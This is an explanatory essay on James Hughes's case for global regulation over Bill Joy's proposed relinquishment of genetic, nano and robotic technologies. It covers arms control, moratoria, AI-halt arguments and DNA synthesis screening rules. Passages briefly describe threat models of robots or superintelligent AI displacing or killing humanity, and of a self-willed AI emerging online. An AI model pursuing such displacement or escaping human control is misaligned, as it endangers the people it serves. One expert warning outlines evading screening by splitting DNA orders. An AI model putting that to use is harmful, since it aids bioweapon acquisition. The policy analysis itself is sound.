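# James Hughes's reply to Bill Joy: regulating dangerous technologies instead of relinquishing them

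## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the first replies

Technological relinquishment is the proposal that humanity should deliberately leave certain dangerous technologies undeveloped. The computer scientist Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave the idea its best-known form in an April 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine. He argued that human extinction could result from what he called GNR technologies, which are genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included artificial intelligence. His warning drew wide attention because of his standing in the computer industry. The American sociologist James Hughes was among those who replied. He agreed that the danger was real but rejected relinquishment and proposed binding global regulation instead.

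### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his worry to a conversation in autumn 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Until then Joy had treated sentient robots as science fiction. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and that the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was likely within twenty years. The forecast about assemblers was wrong, but most of his argument does not depend on the dates.

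Joy's argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to copy itself. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a replicating machine can go on multiplying after its release with no further human action, so the harm from a single accident or malicious act can keep growing. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a service. He argued that with GNR technologies, the damage would be physical.

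Joy feared a different disaster from each field. From genetic engineering he feared a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by his family's murder, releases a disease that kills widely but selectively. From nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", tiny replicators that outcompete natural bacteria and consume the biosphere. From robotics he feared that superior robots would displace people, and he borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison to North American mammals, which displaced South American marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents.

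Joy also thought that individuals and small groups could use these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. GNR technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons in their own laboratories, whereas competing companies were developing GNR technologies for profit.

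Joy's remedy includes limits on research itself because a state can't lock up ideas the way it can lock up plutonium. Ideas need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them, so Joy argues that control has to come before the dangerous knowledge exists or spreads.

Joy considered defence against these technologies and rejected it. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy escaped replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He argued more generally that GNR technologies were too powerful to shield against "in the time frame of interest", and that even a shield that worked would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat.

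Joy gave neither claim much support. The claim about timing assumes that attack will develop faster than defence, but the threat from nanotechnology has been slow to arrive, which has given defenders more time than he expected. The claim about side effects rests on Drexler's shield and a comparison with missile defence. It is hard to see how it applies to a vaccine, although vaccine research may involve keeping and studying the pathogen.

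Having ruled out shields, Joy called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see. He defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He never listed the technologies or the kinds of knowledge. He wrote that humanity would have to agree on what it wanted before it could understand what to give up. Parts of the essay suggest a fairly narrow ban. Joy thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and when discussing enforcement he wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies. His critics mostly attacked a broad ban on whole fields, and much of the dispute arose because Joy had not specified what he wanted to ban.

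Joy gave almost no attention to regulation as an alternative. In a footnote he cited a paper on nanotechnology in which David Forrest argued that legal liability could not handle a risk as large as the destruction of the biosphere, because no developer could cover the cost. That left only government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought" without saying why. Hughes took up this option in his proposal.

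Joy cited arms control as evidence that relinquishment could work. The United States had abandoned the development of biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, it reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the country was safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then wrote the renunciation into international law. Governments gave up these weapons but carried on with microbiology and chemistry, so the precedent supports a narrow relinquishment much better than a broad one.

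### Verification and the oath for scientists

Joy thought relinquishment would need verification, meaning inspection and monitoring to establish whether everyone is keeping to an agreement. He expected this to be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He thought its difficulty was proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, which made verification harder for GNR technologies than it had been for nuclear weapons in 1945. Nuclear technology separated reasonably well into civilian and military uses, while GNR research does not, and monitors could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity.

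Joy therefore called for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". It would have to operate in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. He expected it to conflict with personal privacy and with companies' wish to protect proprietary information, and he predicted strong resistance. To ease the conflict, he suggested only new forms of intellectual property protection, which would let companies be more transparent. He did not say who would inspect, what powers inspectors would have, or what would happen to a state or company that broke the rules.

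Joy's model, the Biological Weapons Convention, was also weak. It had no mechanism for investigation or enforcement, as Hughes (2007) points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, and talks about adding spot inspections had begun only in the 1990s. The system Joy proposed to extend to most of the biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing industries did not yet exist for germ weapons.

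Joy wrote that verifying compliance would also require scientists and engineers to adopt "a strong code of ethical conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath", and to have the courage to blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He said this would answer a call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

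So Joy included the oath to support inspection, and he used the word "enforcing" about relinquishment as a whole. Later accounts tend to omit this. Hughes compares his own plan with calls for abolishing emerging technologies "through voluntary acts of conscience", a phrase that fairly describes the oath but leaves out the inspection and enforcement Joy also asked for.

### Three early replies

The philosopher Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by Extropy Institute. More had helped found the institute to promote transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their capacities and lifespans. He argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Nuclear weapons, he noted, had spread even though they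 were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible developers and leave the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian. He also called relinquishment unethical because these technologies might cure diseases that afflict many people, and he counted ageing and death among the ills to be cured. In a single sentence, he added that relinquishment would in practice lead to authoritarian control and still fail, and he promised a separate response on that point. He proposed speeding up development in open societies and building defences, but did not address Joy's claim that the defences would be as dangerous as the threats.

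Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, was much closer to Joy's position. He shared the fears about self-replication and often defended their plausibility against sceptics, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards miniaturisation, pursued by countless separate projects, so there is no single programme to stop. He also argued that banning a whole field would push it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. A version of the argument on the site of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, introduces this last point with "most importantly".

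Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up specific dangerous designs or practices while continuing other work in the field. One example was a proposed guideline against nanotechnologists building anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, machines would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which could refuse to send them. Kurzweil also proposed oversight by regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. He conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where he thought the danger was closest. He cited the fairly successful containment of computer viruses as reassurance, but this was the one kind of replication that Joy had already described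 as a nuisance. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, though this would help only if they responded in time.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown of Xerox and the researcher Paul Duguid (2001) accused Joy of "tunnel vision", by which they meant projecting a technology forward as though nothing around it would react. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. Their strongest example was genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and consumers held it back within a few years. They argued that replication also depends on its surroundings, because artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions and people can change the conditions in which a dangerous organism spreads, as they did with sanitation and disease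 reporting. They also warned that exaggerating a threat can lead to repressive responses.

Some of Brown and Duguid's confidence rested on their judgement that machines were almost as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which language models have since overturned. Their argument that social forces restrain technology has held up better, but it fits some dangers more than others. The public can stop seed companies because they need customers and permits, but a small group breeding a pathogen in secret, the case that worried Joy most, needs neither. Brown and Duguid answered that laboratories are so interconnected that researchers constantly look over each other's shoulders, but this does not obviously apply to people outside the scientific community.

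### Hughes and his three texts

James Hughes belonged to the political left of the transhumanist movement. He received a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago in 1994 and taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, from 2000. He was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association from 2004 to 2006. In 2004 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes has directed since 2005.

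In *Democratic transhumanism*, Hughes (2005) says he coined that term in 2002, the year of his essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). The term names his position that enhancement technologies should go ahead, with public regulation to make them safe and access for everyone. He later called this position technoprogressivism. It sets him apart from libertarian transhumanists, who distrust state control of technology, and from people who would ban the technologies.

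Three of Hughes's texts are relevant to Joy's proposal. The first is an essay from about 2001, "Relinquishment or Regulation". The second is the 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, which sets out democratic transhumanism as a political programme. The third is a chapter on global technology regulation, written for a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology. The chapter's manuscript is dated August 2007, and the *James J. Hughes CV* lists the published version under 2008. Hughes seems to have written most of it in 2006, since the text treats that year as the present. The chapter answers Joy directly, and its reference list includes none of the three replies described above.

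Searches under several wordings did not turn up the essay of about 2001, and it is missing from both the selected publications in Hughes's CV and a separate list, *Bibliography James Hughes*, that covers 1987 to 2010. The 2007 chapter lists about fifteen works from 2001 in its references, but Hughes cites only one of them in the text. He may have updated an earlier piece and left its sources in place, but that is only an inference, and it does not show how the earlier essay argued its case. Any account of Hughes's reply to Joy therefore has to rest on the 2007 chapter. Much of that chapter draws on later events, including the dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq and an American biodefence programme that began in 2004, so its arguments cannot be assumed to reflect what he thought in 2001.

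## Hughes's arguments that relinquishment would fail

In the 2007 chapter, Hughes argued that states would never carry out a ban on GNR technologies, and that a ban would stop defensive research and leave natural dangers in place. He also argued that voluntary restraint would be inadequate, so binding international regulation was the only option.

### The threat Hughes accepted

Hughes treated engineered pathogens as the least speculative of Joy's fears. Large state bioweapons programmes dated from the 1960s, and by 2006 many countries and organisations had the knowledge and tools to start their own. He also worried about accidents, since a virus modified for medical use might spread or mutate. He thought replicating nanomachines were several decades away. He cited the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who estimated that they could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week but found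 that they would more likely starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

Hughes's account of AI has held up least well. He reasoned that if self-awareness emerges from complex information processing, a self-willed intelligence might already arise spontaneously, because the machines connected through the Internet had together reached the complexity of a human brain. Companies instead built today's AI models deliberately, by training neural networks on huge collections of data with specialised chips. This difference matters for the debate about bans because a training run has an owner and takes place in a data centre, whereas no government could forbid a spontaneous event on the Internet.

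Some critics dismissed all these scenarios as science fiction. Hughes answered that even a slight chance of such a large loss deserves serious attention, citing the first atomic test in 1945 as an example. The physicist Edward Teller had presented calculations suggesting that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, consulted the physicist Arthur Compton. In Hughes's account, Compton judged that if the chance of destroying the atmosphere was three in a million or more, it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to take the risk. By the time of the test, the scientists had shown that ignition was impossible.

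The story comes from an interview that Compton gave the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, and later accounts disagree about the odds. The magazine Nautilus reports a threshold of three in a million, as Hughes does. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, about a ninth of that figure. Both figures are tiny, but with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

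Hughes asked whether three in a million was the right limit and how large the rewards of research must be to justify such a risk, but he didn't answer. The example also fits awkwardly with his conclusion, because under Compton's rule, research should stop if the risk is too high. Nobody can calculate the odds for GNR technologies as physicists could for the bomb, and someone who applied the rule strictly to them might well side with Joy. Hughes avoided this result by claiming that states could not and would not implement a ban, so his argument depends heavily on that claim.

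### The arms-control record

Hughes argued that states had never completely banned a dual-use technology, one whose beneficial and destructive uses are hard to separate, because they wanted the benefits. GNR technologies are also dual-use, and they promise cures, new sources of energy and cleaner industry. He concluded that global bans on them were as unlikely as bans on nuclear and biological technology had been. Max More's essay for Extropy Institute had made a similar claim, but based it on the difficulty of getting everyone to agree rather than on history.

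After the Second World War, many scientists and peace activists proposed that all countries renounce nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers considered the weapons essential to their security, and no international body could enforce a ban. The growth of nuclear power then gave other countries a legitimate reason to produce material that could also go into bombs. The United Nations responded in 1957 by creating the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its main task was the safety of nuclear power, but after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 it increasingly investigated states that might be using civilian reactors as cover for weapons programmes. Hughes considered this kind of agency the only progress arms control had made, and he called that progress slight.

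Hughes's history mixes bans on technologies with bans on weapons. Governments never seriously tried to abolish nuclear physics or microbiology, so there has been no real test of a ban on a whole field. His best evidence against a narrower ban, like the one on biological weapons, is that the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes after 1972. This suggests that states can agree to a narrow ban, but that some will cheat if nobody verifies compliance.

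How much cheating matters depends on the technology. In *Existential Risks*, a paper Hughes lists among his references, Bostrom observed that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, while a single breach could be fatal with machines that replicate in the wild. Governments phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Industry had substitutes, which made this easier, but the case still counts against any general claim that states won't give up a useful technology.

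Bostrom nonetheless largely agreed with Hughes on feasibility. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. This is a better version of Hughes's argument because it states the conditions under which a ban would fail. Hughes called global bans "as unlikely" as earlier ones, then began his next paragraph by saying that relinquishment was "also impossible", although the history he had just told supports only "unlikely".

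### What the United States rejected in 2001

One of Hughes's most important pieces of evidence is wrong. He wrote twice that the Bush administration withdrew the United States from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The country stayed in the convention but rejected a draft protocol, a supplementary agreement that would have added declarations and inspections. The American negotiator Donald Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, told delegates in Geneva on 25 July that his government could not support the draft even with changes, but he named the convention among the arms-control agreements it did support. At a press conference that day, transcribed in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said the convention's prohibitions "remain the solemn obligation" of all 143 member states. Two weeks earlier, according to the State Department's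 International Information Programs, he had told a congressional subcommittee that the United States was not considering withdrawing its support for the convention.

The rejection still did serious damage. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, and that most of the others were unwilling to continue after the American announcement. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate at a review conference later that year. Hughes was also right that the United States acted to protect commercial information and secret biodefence research.

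The United States accepted a ban on biological weapons but refused inspectors. With that correction, the episode suggests that governments find it harder to agree on verification than on prohibition. This is a problem for Joy, who wanted both, and equally for Hughes, whose alternative to a ban depends on inspection.

Mahley's technical objections were more worrying than the commercial ones. Manufacturers make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can visit them all regularly. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would see only a small fraction of these sites, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce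 accurate or complete information. At the press conference, he conceded that investigating particular suspect sites might have some value.

Mahley was defending his government's decision, and other governments thought the same draft was worth having. Secretary of State Colin Powell had claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the draft too. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on President Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol, as Whitehair and Brugger recount. If Harris was right, the outcome depended on who held office, which makes an agreement difficult but not impossible.

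Hughes made a smaller mistake in crediting President Nixon with dismantling the American chemical weapons programme. The arms-control specialist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, records that Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the United States signed the convention. Joy had cited this unilateral step as a precedent for relinquishment.

### Societies that gave technologies up

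In his 2003 book *Enough*, the environmentalist Bill McKibben called for a stop to the development of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. He cited much older precedents, naming Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish as societies that had renounced technologies. The science journalist Ronald Bailey retold and attacked these examples in Reason's *Enough Already*. Between 1405 and 1430, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets of 300 ships, carrying nearly 30,000 people, as far as Arabia and Somalia. Chinese emperors then burned the fleet and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. In McKibben's account, Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries because the samurai considered them crude. The Amish decide among themselves which new technologies to accept.

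Bailey replied that absolute rulers had made the decisions in China and Japan for their own benefit. The samurai had an obvious interest in keeping guns away from peasants. The Amish choose only for themselves and can leave their communities, so Bailey took them as proof that one group's choice of technology need not bind everyone else. McKibben seems to have conceded part of this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?*, he admits that only authoritarian governments have had even remote success in denying progress.

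Bailey's answer concerns who had the right to decide, and it does little to refute McKibben's claim about feasibility. Bailey's point about the Amish also works better for human enhancement, the main subject of his review, than for the disasters Joy feared. A family can refuse genetic enhancement whatever its neighbours do, but an engineered plague would infect people who had refused to build one. McKibben's examples, in turn, don't show that a ban could hold everywhere, as Joy needed. The Chinese and Japanese governments controlled only their own territory, and other countries went on improving ships and guns.

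Present-day advocates of an AI halt use more ordinary examples. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an article on the book's companion website, points out that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. It adds that American governments also restrict drugs, housing and even hairdressing, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. The article says many of these rules do more harm than good, but treats them as proof that governments can hold a technology back.

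The halt they want is fairly narrow. People could keep using current chatbots and self-driving cars, and some medical AI could continue under oversight. Governments would concentrate on the advanced chips and large data centres needed to develop more capable systems. Few people own these, so Bostrom's pessimism about bans applies less to a technology that needs them, although cheaper training methods would make it harder to control.

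The article also challenges Hughes's premise that states would refuse a ban because they wanted the cures and the wealth. Its writers answer that nobody could enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that killed everyone. A government that believed this would see no benefit to weigh against the risk. But persuading governments is hard, and the writers themselves say the main obstacle is that people don't understand the threat. Most of their examples also involve one government regulating an industry inside its own borders. Hughes never denied that regulation can slow or shrink an industry, and these examples don't prove that rival states would all observe a halt.

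### Defence against people who break a ban

Hughes argues that some states and terrorist groups will develop dangerous technologies whatever a treaty says. To defend themselves, other countries will need vaccines, detectors and countermeasures, which researchers can't develop without studying the same pathogens or machines. A complete ban would therefore leave the countries that obeyed it exposed. Glenn Reynolds, a board member of a group that promotes nanotechnology, had made a related point soon after Joy's essay appeared. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he warned that limits might slow constructive technologies and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability" during which dangerous uses have the advantage.

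This is a good argument against the kind of ban Hughes had in mind. He wrote of a "complete ban" on work with certain pathogens and a "comprehensive ban" on nanotechnology or robotics. The Biological Weapons Convention is much narrower, forbidding weapons but allowing defence. The United States was a member while running what Mahley called the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks. An exemption for defence lets cheats hide weapons work, as Mahley complained about the exclusions in the draft protocol, but regulation that permits defensive research has the same problem.

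Hughes also overstated the progress of defences against biological weapons. He credited Bioshield, an American programme begun in 2004 to encourage companies to develop vaccines and treatments, with helping to make the country able to respond to such weapons. But later in the same chapter, he reported that the programme had failed to attract pharmaceutical companies, which did not expect the products to be profitable enough.

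Defence may lag behind attack even with generous funding. Bostrom thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. He also noted that a mouse virus that researchers had accidentally made more lethal killed half of the vaccinated mice. Hughes did not consider Bostrom's conclusion that if a leading laboratory developed a general-purpose molecular assembler before defences were ready, governments should limit its uses and stop it from spreading until they had reliable countermeasures. He supported using force against a state that refused, if persuasion failed. More generally, Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. On this view, the need for defence is a reason for a moratorium (a temporary halt until stated conditions are met), so long as it exempts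 defensive work.

Hughes explicitly rejected moratoria, partly in response to ETC, a watchdog group that had called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until people had investigated the safety issues and dealt with the social effects. But he offered no separate argument against temporary halts, and scientists had already carried out a narrow one. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines.

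### Natural dangers and ageing

Hughes also argued that a ban would deprive people of protection from natural threats, because GNR technologies could make them less vulnerable to new diseases, earthquakes, floods and asteroids. He thought anti-ageing research might save billions of lives this century. He concluded that, over a period of decades, renouncing technology "may be more existentially risky" than developing it.

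Of the dangers on this list, a large asteroid could conceivably end humanity, but floods and ageing kill people without threatening the species. If extinction is the concern, the comparison with technological dangers probably counts against Hughes. Bostrom judged that the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries would come from advanced technology, because humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. He cautioned that this long survival may be misleading, since a species destroyed by such hazards would not be around to notice.

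In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Philippe Verdoux (2009) compares the risk of an asteroid strike with Bostrom's estimate of at least a 25 per cent chance that humanity will destroy itself within a hundred years. An asteroid a kilometre across strikes about once in half a million years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Bostrom's estimate is a subjective guess, but it is more than a thousand times larger. Verdoux also argues that a defence against a new technological danger only returns people to roughly the level of safety they had before. Even so, he considers broad relinquishment riskier than developing enhancement technologies, so a pessimist about technology can still agree with Hughes about bans.

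Ageing carries more weight if the aim is to save as many living people as possible. Suppose a pause delayed anti-ageing treatments long enough that 300 million more people died. Counting only the roughly 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, the pause would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 4.5 percentage points. That threshold would be far lower if future generations were counted, or if the treatments might not have worked. Hughes did not say how he would weigh these things against each other.

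Hughes would have had less need to make this argument if the ban were narrow. A ban on machines that can replicate in the wild would probably do little to delay a cancer drug, and it need not affect research on ageing.

### The limits of voluntary restraint

Hughes did not think scientists, companies or individual governments could manage the danger by regulating themselves. He called codes of ethics and professional self-regulation "welcome first steps" and thought they could buy time, especially if the leading countries restricted exports of technologies with military uses. But companies want to keep their trade secrets and states want to protect their autonomy. He concluded that GNR technologies, like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, required binding international rules and agencies with the power to enforce them.

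American policy in 2001 supports his complaint. After rejecting the protocol, Mahley suggested codes of ethics and a stronger Australia Group, in which like-minded countries coordinate their export controls. Neither would have given inspectors access to a suspicious laboratory. The pause in DNA experiments shows that voluntary restraint can work, but it depended on a fairly small community of scientists who had reasons to cooperate, whereas a terrorist group has no reason to follow a code of ethics.

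This argument does little to refute Joy, who had asked for verification and enforcement as well as an oath. It mainly completes a process of elimination. Hughes held that states would not ban GNR technologies and that voluntary measures could not control them, so he turned to transnational regulation. This reasoning leaves out two options that an international agency could administer: an enforced ban on particular designs or experiments, and an enforced moratorium.

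## The global regulation Hughes proposed

Hughes wanted to bring GNR technologies under the existing international rules on arms, environmental hazards and product safety, and to make those rules much stronger. In 2006 he found little effective regulation of these technologies. The Codex Alimentarius, a set of food standards run by two United Nations agencies, covered genetically modified crops, but countries were free to ignore it. For AI he found only intellectual property law and American export controls on products such as encryption software. Security Council resolutions required every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but most countries had not updated their laws to meet their international commitments.

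Some international enforcement worked against the regulation Hughes proposed. The World Trade Organization was about to rule that the European Union could not restrict genetically modified crops without proof that they were unsafe. Hughes expected countries that tried to restrict nanomaterials to face a similar test.

### Agreements, inspectors and penalties

The plan begins with binding agreements on the safety of GNR technologies. National and international agencies would check that states, companies and laboratories complied. Violators would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

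Hughes offered two models for this kind of enforcement. The first was the Genocide Convention, under which, as he described it, countries would admit international investigators and the Security Council would act to stop a genocide. He conceded that this had failed in Darfur, where the United Nations could not compel Sudan to cooperate. His better example was intellectual property, where governments must stop domestic firms from violating foreign copyrights and patents or face sanctions. But powerful industries had lobbied for those rules to protect their own patents, and few companies were lobbying to have their laboratories inspected.

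Hughes did not say who would decide that a state had broken the rules, or who would command the force. Several of the countries with the most advanced laboratories are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto action against themselves. Using force against a nuclear power would also risk a catastrophe as bad as many that the regime is meant to prevent.

Wilson (2012) proposed a single treaty to create a similar regime in *Emerging Technologies*, an article published by the institute Hughes directed. A body of experts would monitor the technologies, and either that body or a separate court would impose penalties. Each country would pass its own laws on laboratory safety, dangerous publications and the sale of equipment. Wilson wanted every country to join, since researchers could otherwise move to a country without rules. But he expected governments to want a veto over the experts,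 which could let a country block findings about its own laboratories.

### Watching laboratories and publications

Hughes thought monitoring would have to be even more invasive than the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear power. Dangerous biological or nanotechnological work can fit into a very small laboratory, so even inspectors allowed to go anywhere at any time might not know where to look. He cited a 2004 proposal for checking biotechnology sites without exposing commercial or military secrets, but said such systems can always be deceived.

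He therefore wanted automated systems that would look for the effects of dangerous technology. Satellites would search for the heat given off by replicating nanomachines, an idea he took from Robert Freitas. The World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network would identify new epidemics and help develop and distribute vaccines. The companies and public bodies that fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for self-willed AI.

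All of these systems would detect threats that were already loose. That could save many lives if the threat spread slowly, but Hughes insisted that regulation had to be in place before a catastrophe. Prevention would depend more on his proposed controls on laboratories, which would have to track materials, keep records, and train and vet their staff.

Hughes also wanted intelligence agencies to scan scientific publications for dangerous lines of research. National and international reviewers would examine certain kinds of work before publication and could remove passages. The United States had set up an advisory board on such research in 2004, but he complained that the measures applied only to federally funded facilities.

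Hughes's position on this point was close to Joy's. He noted that in a 2005 *New York Times* article, Joy and Kurzweil condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Hughes would let researchers pursue more of the knowledge that Joy had wanted to limit in his essay, but would restrict what they could publish.

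### Safer designs and public money

Hughes proposed building some of the protection into the products. He defended sterile genetically modified seeds, which environmentalists had condemned, as the best way to stop engineered genes from spreading. Nanomachines could be designed to need particular materials to reproduce, and small factories that used them could run on encrypted software that blocked the production of dangerous goods. He was less confident about AI, because he thought programming fixed moral rules into a mind that could learn and reflect would probably work about as well as moral education does on people. He still hoped engineers could add secure failsafes.

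Hughes expected companies to neglect this research because preventing a hypothetical catastrophe is a poor investment. He proposed national and international funds, with a targeted tax on the firms that profit from risky technologies. He wanted to avoid repeating the mistake of the American Price-Anderson Act of the 1950s, which gave the nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public accident insurance without making it solve the problem of long-term waste.

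Hughes thought the funds would help regulation stimulate more innovation than it prevented. He argued that most twentieth-century innovation had come from large laboratories that already worked under regulation. This shows that research can continue under regulation, but not that regulation speeds it up. The funds are the easiest part of his plan to start, because a government can pay for vaccine research without waiting for a treaty. A tax is harder for one country to introduce alone, since foreign competitors would not have to pay it.

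### Controls on DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence stored on a computer. Hughes endorsed a proposal by the Harvard geneticist George Church to fit every synthesiser with an electronic locator and program it not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories, and an international authority would register the machines. Hughes did not say what that authority could do about a hidden machine or a country that declined to take part.

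Others were considering national versions of the idea at about the same time. *Synthetic Genomics*, by Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, listed registering DNA synthesizers and licensing their owners among the options. In October 2007 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that no regulations on synthesis existed and suggested a law requiring companies to screen all orders.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Screening remained largely voluntary for many years afterwards, led by an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Church was still campaigning for tighter controls in January 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*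 (2024).

That April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed set screening practices. The first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts, but they took eighteen months.

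The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is much stricter, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software by trying to get past it. Except for limited offline use, the machines must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, a rule close to what Church proposed. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a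 whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not bind privately funded laboratories, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other doubts from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a terrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new machines and that many ways to alter DNA don't require synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed verified screening as real progress but was unsure that NIST would get enough money for the work.

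Rules on synthetic DNA vary between countries. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, British guidance of October 2024 applies to all users and suppliers, however they are funded. France regulates synthetic versions of dangerous pathogens but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Singapore's export controls cover synthetic DNA, but its main domestic law on dangerous organisms lists only natural pathogens. An international technical standard for screening appeared in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

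Nineteen years after Hughes's chapter, the United States has something like Church's safeguards for part of its own research, but the international register does not exist. The American policy has the same limit that Hughes criticised in the 2004 measures, but it shows that a government can use its research budget as leverage to begin without the consent of other governments.

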